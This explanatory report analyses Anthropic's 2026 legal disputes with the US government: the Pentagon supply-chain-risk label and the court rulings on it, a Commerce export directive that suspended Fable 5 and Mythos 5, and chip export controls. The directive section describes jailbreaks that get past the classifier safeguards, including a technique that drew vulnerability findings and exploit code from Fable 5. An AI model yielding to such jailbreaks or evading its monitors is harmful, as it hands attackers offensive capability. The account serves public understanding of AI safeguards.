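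At the oral argument on 19 May, the panel was openly divided. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Henderson saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department". Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, were more worried about the technology. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Katsas saying Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and Rao calling it "a fundamental black box".

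Meanwhile, Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to reconsider. On 19 March, after the exclusion had taken effect, the Pentagon had sent a fuller notice with its supporting documents, and Anthropic had responded to it. Hegseth denied the request on 3 June. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 24 June the D.C. Circuit combined a second Anthropic petition with the original and asked for another round of briefs. Anthropic filed the last of these on 3 August, the day before it announced Cuéllar's appointment.

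In San Francisco, Lin heard arguments on 30 July about whether she could decide the case without a trial. She had sent the lawyers five questions in advance, according to a live account by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. When the lawyers discussed whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the government's counsel would not give a yes or no answer.

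This was the position on 4 August:

| Government action | Status on 4 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin's injunction blocked it |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic | Lin's injunction blocked it |
| Section 3252 designation | Lin's injunction blocked it |
| Section 4713 designation | In force, with Anthropic's petition pending |
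| The Pentagon's 180-day removal of Claude | Four weeks from its deadline; the Section 4713 designation gave it a legal basis |

Reuters correctly reported on the day of the appointment that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, but by then the blacklist no longer covered the whole government. Hegseth could have withdrawn the remaining part without waiting for a court ruling, so Anthropic had reason to keep talking to the administration while its lawyers fought the case, whoever ran its government relations.

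### Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Under the First Amendment test she applied, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same even without the speech.

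The government did not contest that its measures would discourage speech. It argued that Anthropic's contract position was not speech and that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if the company had refused without public comment. It pointed out that Amodei had advocated AI safety for years without punishment, that the government acted only when he rejected the contract term, and that Michael kept negotiating after the public criticism.

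Lin rejected each point. The two usage limits had been in force for two years without any official describing them as a security risk. Hegseth first threatened a designation after the dispute reached the newspapers, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Both posts attacked the company's attitude and ideology, and Michael complained about the press in his memorandum. She thought the continued negotiations made the government look worse, because the Pentagon could hardly have believed that Anthropic was a saboteur if it was close to signing a contract with the company.

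Most of this is persuasive, but the ultimatum of 24 February doesn't fit Lin's view well. Hegseth tied the threatened designation to a contract term and a date, which suggests that refusing the term would have been enough to trigger it. Lin answered that accepting the term could not have saved Anthropic from the designation, because the government later said it would worry about hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract said. That infers a lot about Hegseth's motives in February from something lawyers wrote months later. The breadth of the measures is better evidence of punishment, because an official worried about Claude in weapons systems has no reason to care whether the Federal Housing Finance Agency uses it.

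Lin's due process ruling was about whether the government had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before blacklisting it. The Fifth Amendment normally requires this when the government damages a company's reputation and takes away its right to compete for federal work, as it had done to Anthropic. The government can act first in an emergency, but Lin found none, and it is hard to see one in a plan that kept Claude in use for up to six months.

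Earlier notice might also have changed the decision, because Anthropic could have used a single meeting to correct the mistake behind Michael's main fear. He thought the company could interfere with Claude during an operation. On 17 March he told the court that it was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off, but by 24 March he had dropped that claim and was writing only about the risk from updates.

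Lin also found that the designation did not meet the requirements of Section 3252. She read the law as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms, and she saw nothing to suggest that it would resort to sabotage if the government refused them. By the time of her ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining basis for the designation was distrust of the company.

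The Pentagon had also skipped safeguards. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but no document discussed any, and his letters to Congress omitted the explanation that the law requires. Michael had written the risk assessment in place of the under secretary for intelligence. He said his office had taken over that job for AI after a reorganisation, but the Pentagon had not changed its regulation. He was a poor choice in any case, because he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the same time.

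Lin called the record "slim". Every document supporting the designation was dated 2 or 3 March or came from the litigation, except for a vendor's due diligence report dated two days after the ultimatum. She concluded that officials had written the justification to fit a decision Hegseth had already announced, which made the designation arbitrary as well as unlawful.

Anthropic lost outright on its claim that Trump had no constitutional or statutory power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin answered that the company had cited procurement laws only in passing and that exceeding a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. She could block agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliatory and came without notice, but she did not hold that a president can never give such an order. She also ruled for several agencies that had not acted on the order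 and, on one claim, for five others that had taken only provisional steps.

The judge left the exact relief to a separate order and refused to delay it for seven days. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

### The case for operational control

The Pentagon had a better argument than its memorandum conveyed. Commanders need to know before an operation starts that a tool will work and that nobody will dispute their right to use it. A supplier that reserves a say over lawful military uses makes that harder to be sure of, even if it never acts on its objections.

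Two episodes gave the worry some basis. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the usage limits. Lin saw this as an offer of flexibility, and it was, because the alternative was no exception. But an officer facing an incoming attack would hardly want to have to call Anthropic for one.

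The other episode followed the 3 January operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. An Anthropic executive questioned a Pentagon contractor about Claude's use in the operation. Press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir, a data analysis company. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the exchange, and Amodei told officials before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop it. The episode is weak evidence of planned sabotage, though it understandably alarmed officials who had just relied on Claude in a dangerous mission.

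Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made the argument more carefully the day after Lin's ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that national security cannot put the government beyond judicial review and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer had a stake in the dispute because he had filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, from groups including former judges, retired military officers and Catholic theologians.

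Most people would rather have elected officials than a company's executives decide how the armed forces fight. In his February statement, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and claimed only a right to decide what Anthropic sells. The disagreement becomes harder to resolve once the military depends on a product that only a few companies can make, because refusing to sell it then starts to resemble a veto.

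All this is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it could do, but a weaker reason for a formal finding that Anthropic might sabotage military systems. The Pentagon replied that ordinary purchasing decisions would not keep Claude out of products supplied by subcontractors. Lin noted that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum, and she pointed to a rule against subcontracting with companies that the government has suspended or debarred. But the government would have to suspend or debar Anthropic before the rule applied, and the rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include some versions of Claude.

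### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

Four weeks after Lin's decision, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Rao joined it, and Henderson dissented. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a small site that covers AI disputes, quotes both opinions at length.

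The majority's argument depends on the word "manipulate". Anthropic decides through training how each version of Claude behaves, including what it refuses to do, and a refusal denies the Pentagon a function it wants. Katsas considered this manipulation under the 2018 law. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

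This reading let the majority avoid the technical point Michael had gotten wrong. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch" for a deployed model. Katsas replied that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber" and would need new versions, which Anthropic does shape. Lin had also considered future versions but found them less worrying, because the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it.

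The majority rejected Anthropic's other arguments more briefly. It held that Hegseth did not have to examine every possible use of Claude by every contractor before choosing "a clean break". It considered any mistake in skipping advance notice harmless, because Anthropic had since responded to the Pentagon's evidence and failed to persuade Hegseth. It also held that due process allowed the Pentagon to skip advance notice because it needed to act quickly. It rejected the free speech claim because it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

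The harmless-error argument is the least convincing. By June, Hegseth had publicly called his decision final and had spent three months defending it in two courts. An official in that position is much harder to persuade than one who has not yet decided, so Anthropic's failure to persuade him in June is weak evidence that it would have failed in February.

Henderson thought "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She concluded that Congress had not meant the statute to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

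The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes in its summary that Henderson argued Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply-chain risk. That is the opposite of her quoted position, and she would have had little reason to dissent on the statute if she believed it. The summary probably omits the word "not" by mistake.

Both readings of the statute are possible. Katsas's reading is closer to the dictionary, and Congress chose broader language in 2018 than in 2010. But every developer trains its models and decides what they will refuse, so on his reading every AI supplier arguably manipulates its product. The law would then do little to separate dangerous suppliers from safe ones, leaving that choice to the secretary. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different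 kind of threat.

### Whether both rulings can stand

Both rulings can legally stand because each court reviewed a separate action under a separate statute. Lin answers to the Ninth Circuit and does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit, which has sole authority over Section 4713. The two courts also do not disagree on the definitions. Katsas wrote that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of Section 3252. A company that openly restricts its product can fall outside Section 3252's definition of an "adversary" who subverts a system and still be a "person" who manipulates one under Section 4713.

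The constitutional rulings are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth signed both determinations on the same day, and Michael's memorandum supplied the reasons for both. Yet Lin concluded that the government was punishing speech, while the majority concluded that it was responding to a rejected contract term.

The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin was judging the February posts as well as the formal designation, and the posts contain most of the abuse and the most excessive orders. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is a more normal thing for a defence secretary to want. The Pentagon could have had a genuine reason to stop using Claude even if Trump and Hegseth also lashed out at Anthropic in public.

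The courts also seem to have had different speech in mind. In its main sentence on the subject, the majority denied that the Pentagon acted because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Lin's finding was mostly about Amodei's more recent public criticism of the Pentagon's contract demand. The majority's denial does not address Michael's written statement that this kind of publicity had increased the risk. For the formal designation, the evidence of motive is more mixed than either ruling suggests, since the ultimatum supports the majority and the memorandum supports Lin.

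The courts disagree on whether the Pentagon denied Anthropic due process in March. Lin ruled that it did, finding no urgency that could justify acting before giving notice, but the majority found that there was such urgency. Lin relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own 18 August ruling that the Pentagon should have given notice before labelling Hesai, a technology company, a "Chinese military company".

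Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Other agencies can use Claude, and defence contractors can use it for non-military business.

### The label after September

Before the D.C. Circuit ruled, Anthropic tried to use Lin's decision in its appeal. Government lawyers responded that the two designations were distinct actions and that her ruling did not undermine the Section 4713 designation, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (3 September 2026). The appeals court agreed three weeks later. By then, officials elsewhere in the administration were sounding friendlier, but the Pentagon's legal position had not changed since March.

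The 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed in the same week as that filing. Lin's injunction had never required the Pentagon to keep using Claude, so the removal could continue. How far it had got by then is less certain. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the March notice. But during the summer, the government's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated, and argued that the company therefore did not need an injunction. The government may have stopped or reversed the cancellations once the injunction took effect.

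Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The law does not require this. But a contractor that uses Claude in one department and works for the Pentagon in another has to prove that the two never mix, and some will find it cheaper to drop Claude. Anthropic can therefore lose business that the designation does not legally cover. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) about the uncertainty for contractors.

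On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also cited the conflict with Lin's ruling and the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon declined to comment on pending litigation.

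Full courts rarely agree to rehear cases, but this petition has better prospects than most. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably take it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and they were chosen because they ended in reversal. The split panel and the disagreement with Lin give at least as much reason to expect a rehearing.

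The Ninth Circuit could still become important. The parties agreed to pause the government's appeal of the March injunction there until the D.C. Circuit ruled. That appeal has lost most of its purpose, since a final ruling normally replaces a preliminary injunction. The government would need to appeal the August decision itself to overturn Lin's findings on retaliation. In late November, almost four months after Cuéllar's appointment, the D.C. Circuit case was still open and the Section 4713 designation remained in force.

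## The government's export order on Anthropic's newest models

On 12 June 2026, while both blacklist cases were still in court, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic shut off both models for every user that night, so this separate action affected far more people than the blacklist. The government lifted this model export directive on 30 June.

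### The models and their safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The company had announced a similar model, Mythos Preview, in April and judged it too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

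Fable and Mythos share a model, so only the safeguards keep a Fable user from Mythos's hacking ability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the most important safeguards, called classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look like dangerous cybersecurity work. Users can sometimes get past them with an unusual prompt, known as a jailbreak. Anthropic therefore set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so that a minor jailbreak would probably unlock only something harmless. A "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, is much more serious. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June, though Anthropic had said at launch that probably no model could resist every jailbreak.

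### What officials feared

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government issued the directive after learning of their report. According to S&P Global (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would not confirm this to a House committee in July. He said the order came from the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

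Lutnick's letter named the kind of danger that the regulation covers, but apparently offered no evidence that these models posed it. Press accounts that seem to disagree about whether he gave a reason can therefore both be right. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, says Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions.

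David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a more specific account, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that the jailbreak gave users something like a working cyber weapon, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

Anthropic thought the danger was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In later tests, the company found that GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and an older Claude model could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

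These tests are good evidence that the Amazon technique gave attackers little they did not already have, though Anthropic ran them itself and its first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. They do not fully address the government's worry, because a small leak from a model with Mythos's abilities is more alarming than the same output from Haiku, since the next leak could be much worse. But there is no public evidence that the technique produced anything worse. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

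The government's own testers may also have disagreed with Lutnick. Kessler told Congress that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for assessing models. Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the original and improved safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong". That is the company's paraphrase, but inventing it would have been risky while negotiating with the same department.

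Accounts also differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. According to the same report, the administration contacted the company about the problem on Friday, the day of the order. If Sacks's request also came that day, Anthropic had at most a few hours to decide, and its refusal looks less reckless than Sacks suggested.

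### How export law can reach a user in California

American export rules cover information as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, "technology" includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Releasing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". For example, showing controlled blueprints to a visiting French engineer at an American laboratory counts as exporting them to France.

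The rule applies to a "foreign person", which excludes permanent residents as well as citizens, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. Anthropic and most reporters used the phrase "foreign nationals", which is a little too broad because it includes permanent residents, whom the directive did not cover.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They take effect without public comment, and Kessler said that, unlike licence applications, they do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 p.m. The company needed a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign person anywhere, and Lutnick threatened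 criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers Lutnick cited. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The second allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will obtain an item. The second power suits concerns about China or Russia, but Lutnick also applied it to users in Canada and Japan, a breadth the law firm called unprecedented.

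A harder problem is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates three things the government might be trying to control:

- **The weights**, the numbers that make up a trained model. They are the clearest case of "technology", but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only employees who work with them directly.
- **The model's answers.** Instructions for a cyberattack might count as technology if someone needs them to make a controlled item. However, Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not specify any kind of answer.
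- **Access to the running model.** A user sends a prompt and gets a reply without ever seeing the weights or the source code.

Only the power to control access to the models would justify an order as broad as Lutnick's, and that power has the weakest legal support. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked this power.

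The government could reply that enough access to a model amounts to a transfer. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of distillation, in which a developer asks a rival's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the Harvard essay compares distillation to rebuilding a program's source code from its runnable version, which is possible with effort. The regulations still do not treat giving a foreigner the runnable version as a deemed export.

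The export lawyer Loveless (2026) gives the best defence of the directive in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believed that foreigners could obtain dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. That is a good reason to act quickly, but it does not give BIS a power that Congress has not granted. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made this argument about BIS's authority in a lawsuit on 23 June. The government lifted the directive a week later, leaving the court with much less to decide.

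### Why everyone lost access

Reuters described the order as a ban on sales to foreigners, which is close to its terms, though the order also covered free use and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Other outlets described a complete withdrawal, which was the order's effect.

Anthropic withdrew the models from Americans because Lutnick's order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. It could have blocked most customers abroad by location, but the order also covered foreigners in the United States, and an internet address in Chicago does not show whether the user is a citizen.

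This explains Fable 5 better than Mythos 5, which had only a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic could have asked those organisations to keep foreign employees away from the model, but that would have been hard to arrange on a Friday evening. When Lutnick restored some partners' access two weeks later, he explicitly exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so those employees had evidently been part of the problem.

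| Users | Access after 12 June | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 users, American or foreign | None | From 1 July, worldwide |
| Approved US organisations using Mythos 5 | None | After the government's approval on 26 June |
| Other Glasswing partners | None to Mythos 5 | Still under discussion on 30 June |
| Users of other Claude models | Unchanged | Not applicable |

Officials may well have wanted the models offline for everyone. According to Sacks, the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and a withdrawal would have affected Americans too. No existing law clearly allowed the government to recall an AI model, but export law allowed it to act against foreigners immediately. An analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly concluded that the order probably focused on foreigners because of the only legal tool available.

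### The talks and the return of the models

Anthropic complied with the order and started negotiating. Its technical staff spoke to officials almost every day and met them at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Much of the known negotiation was with that department, although Axios described the trip as an effort to clean up a "White House fight". Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials. According to people familiar with the talks cited by Fortune (2026), Amodei stayed in the background, which helped reduce friction.

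That detail suggests that Anthropic got on better with the administration when someone other than Amodei represented it. But Anthropic got its models back by relying on engineers and an existing executive, five weeks before it announced Cuéllar's appointment as chief global affairs officer. The directive may still have convinced the company that it needed a permanent negotiator.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that the talks had made "significant progress". He allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

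Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic also announced that access to Mythos 5 was "restored", but only selected partners had ever had access, and the company was still working with the government to readmit some of them.

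Anthropic published four commitments to the government:

1. **Early access.** It will give government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards. Officials can test both before broad release, with Anthropic staff to help them.
2. **Information sharing.** It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government and let it test the new safeguards. It will also share threat intelligence reports before publishing them and take part in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
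3. **Joint research.** It will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide computing power for official testing.
4. **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers on voluntary security and evaluation rules for the whole industry.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It proposed scoring how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can use it and how easily others can find it. If the company's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. If the two sides had already agreed on a scale, they could have debated the technique's score before Lutnick sent the letter.

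It is hard to tell what the government gained from the settlement. Anthropic said its list combined new proposals with work it was already doing, but did not say which items were new. It also did not specify the length of the early access or the amount of computing power. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that he did not elaborate. The published commitments give officials a chance to test new models but no right to veto them.

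The evidence behind the directive was also not made public. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. They asked which technical tests he had relied on, whether other models had the same capability and what Anthropic had to do to regain access. Kessler's general answers in July did not settle any of these questions.

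### The June executive order on early access

Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed an executive order on how the government and AI developers should handle such models. In May he had cancelled the signing of an earlier draft because he worried it could slow American companies in their race with China. The final version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

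Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose trusted partners for early use. Under the text, that access comes before the planned release to those partners, so the public could wait longer than the 30 days that news reports usually describe.

One section of the order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Anthropic had been helping several agencies, including two White House offices, develop this voluntary approach shortly before the Commerce Department used a compulsory one against it. The voluntary framework did not yet exist on 12 June. The administration finished it in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing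 System* (2026).

### GPT-5.6 and whether the government singled out Anthropic

The government also sought to restrict OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the release to a small group of approved partners, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month and had expected a staggered launch, but not one this restrictive. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and said this kind of government access process should not become the default. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

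Both times officials restricted a model, they were worried about hacking, approved the first users and kept the model from the general public for about two or three weeks. Axios concluded in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the government was no longer singling out Anthropic.

But OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product already on sale or face criminal penalties. Sacks would say that Anthropic also received a request and refused it. If so, the difference in treatment partly reflects the companies' own choices. OpenAI also benefited from having just seen what could happen to a company that refused.

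The GPT-5.6 case is also weak evidence about officials' motives two weeks earlier. Around 15 June the government was reportedly not planning similar export controls on other models with comparable abilities, and GPT-5.5 stayed on the market although it could find the same vulnerabilities. Hegseth, who had no formal role in the order, publicly celebrated it as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. His reaction shows that a senior official was pleased to see the company in trouble, but it doesn't show that Lutnick acted out of similar hostility.

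The security concern was probably real, and bad relations probably made a compromise harder on 12 June. If officials had mainly wanted to punish Anthropic, they would have had little reason to restrict OpenAI or to lift the order after 18 days. Hostility could still explain why they used their harshest tool so quickly.

### Whether this amounted to licensing

By late June, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could offer its best new model to the public without the administration's agreement, as would be the case under a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order had created a mandatory approval system and labeled it voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reached the same conclusion. Kessler supported this argument in July when he said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they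 did not follow the order's voluntary path, since a company that expects punishment for refusing a request will treat it as an order.

The best argument against this view starts with the fact that Trump's order imposes no legal duty on developers. An article in Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any attempt to create a permit system without authority from Congress. OpenAI could legally have refused the request. The directive to Anthropic covered two models and ended once the company had dealt with a particular problem. Mayer Brown said BIS may have been trying only to control the models' offensive hacking abilities, rather than claim authority over AI models in general.

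The Center for American Progress went too far in calling the directive a "stark contradiction" of the June order. The clause ruling out licensing applies only to the section on new models, and another clause preserves each department's existing powers. Lutnick could therefore use export law without violating the June order, provided that export law gave him the power.

The critics have the better argument about how the system worked in practice. In June and July, companies and the administration both acted as if the most capable models needed government permission, which could be refused. But the system lacked most of what makes licensing tolerable to companies, such as a published standard, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal.

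Anthropic objected to the procedure more than to the power. In an essay that June, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. The company repeated in its 12 June statement that it supported such a power under a fair and transparent law. It was asking Congress to formalise the kind of power the administration had just used against it by letter, while the White House still officially rejected licensing.

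## The separate dispute over chip exports to China

Since early 2025 Anthropic has called for restrictions on AI chip exports, arguing that the administration lets too much American computing power reach China. This dispute is older than the one in June 2026, when Anthropic objected to the Commerce Department using export law to restrict its own models. Its main opponent on chips is Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and the White House mostly took Nvidia's side until November 2026.

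### How the controls measure a chip

The Biden administration introduced chip export controls in October 2022 to keep advanced processors from China's military and surveillance agencies, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. A year later, the administration sorted the controlled chips into two simpler categories in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023). Both categories depend mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a score for how much arithmetic a chip can do.

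TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the length corrects for this. If different lengths give different results, the highest one counts. Nvidia's H20 can do 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and its H200 can do 1,979 trillion:

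- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368
- H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) gives the H200's speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second and describes the chip as 13 times as fast as the H20. That speed assumes the chip can skip half its calculations because the numbers are zero. The government's measure, TPP, excludes this shortcut and puts the H200 at 6.7 times as powerful as the H20.

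A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more always needs a licence for China. Since January 2026, officials have considered applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 case by case. They normally refuse applications for chips at or above that level.

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Share of the 4,800 licence threshold | 49% | 330% |
| Share of the 21,000 ceiling for case-by-case review | 11% | 75% |

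Some chips that score below 4,800 also need a licence, including many data-centre chips that score 2,400 or more. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to fit the 2023 rule, so it scores 32 points below 2,400.

TPP leaves out memory, which matters a great deal when a chatbot writes an answer because the chip spends much of that time fetching data. The H20 fetches data much faster than its TPP suggests. The January rule therefore also caps memory bandwidth at 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the H200 is under that cap at 4,800. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just below the rule's TPP limit. Officials seem to have chosen which products to allow and then set the limits to fit them.

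### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 after all, which stopped the sales. The administration reversed this decision in July. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips in China. The agreement raised little money because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

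On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much stronger H200, with the government taking 25 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Its main conditions were:

- Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
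- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them.
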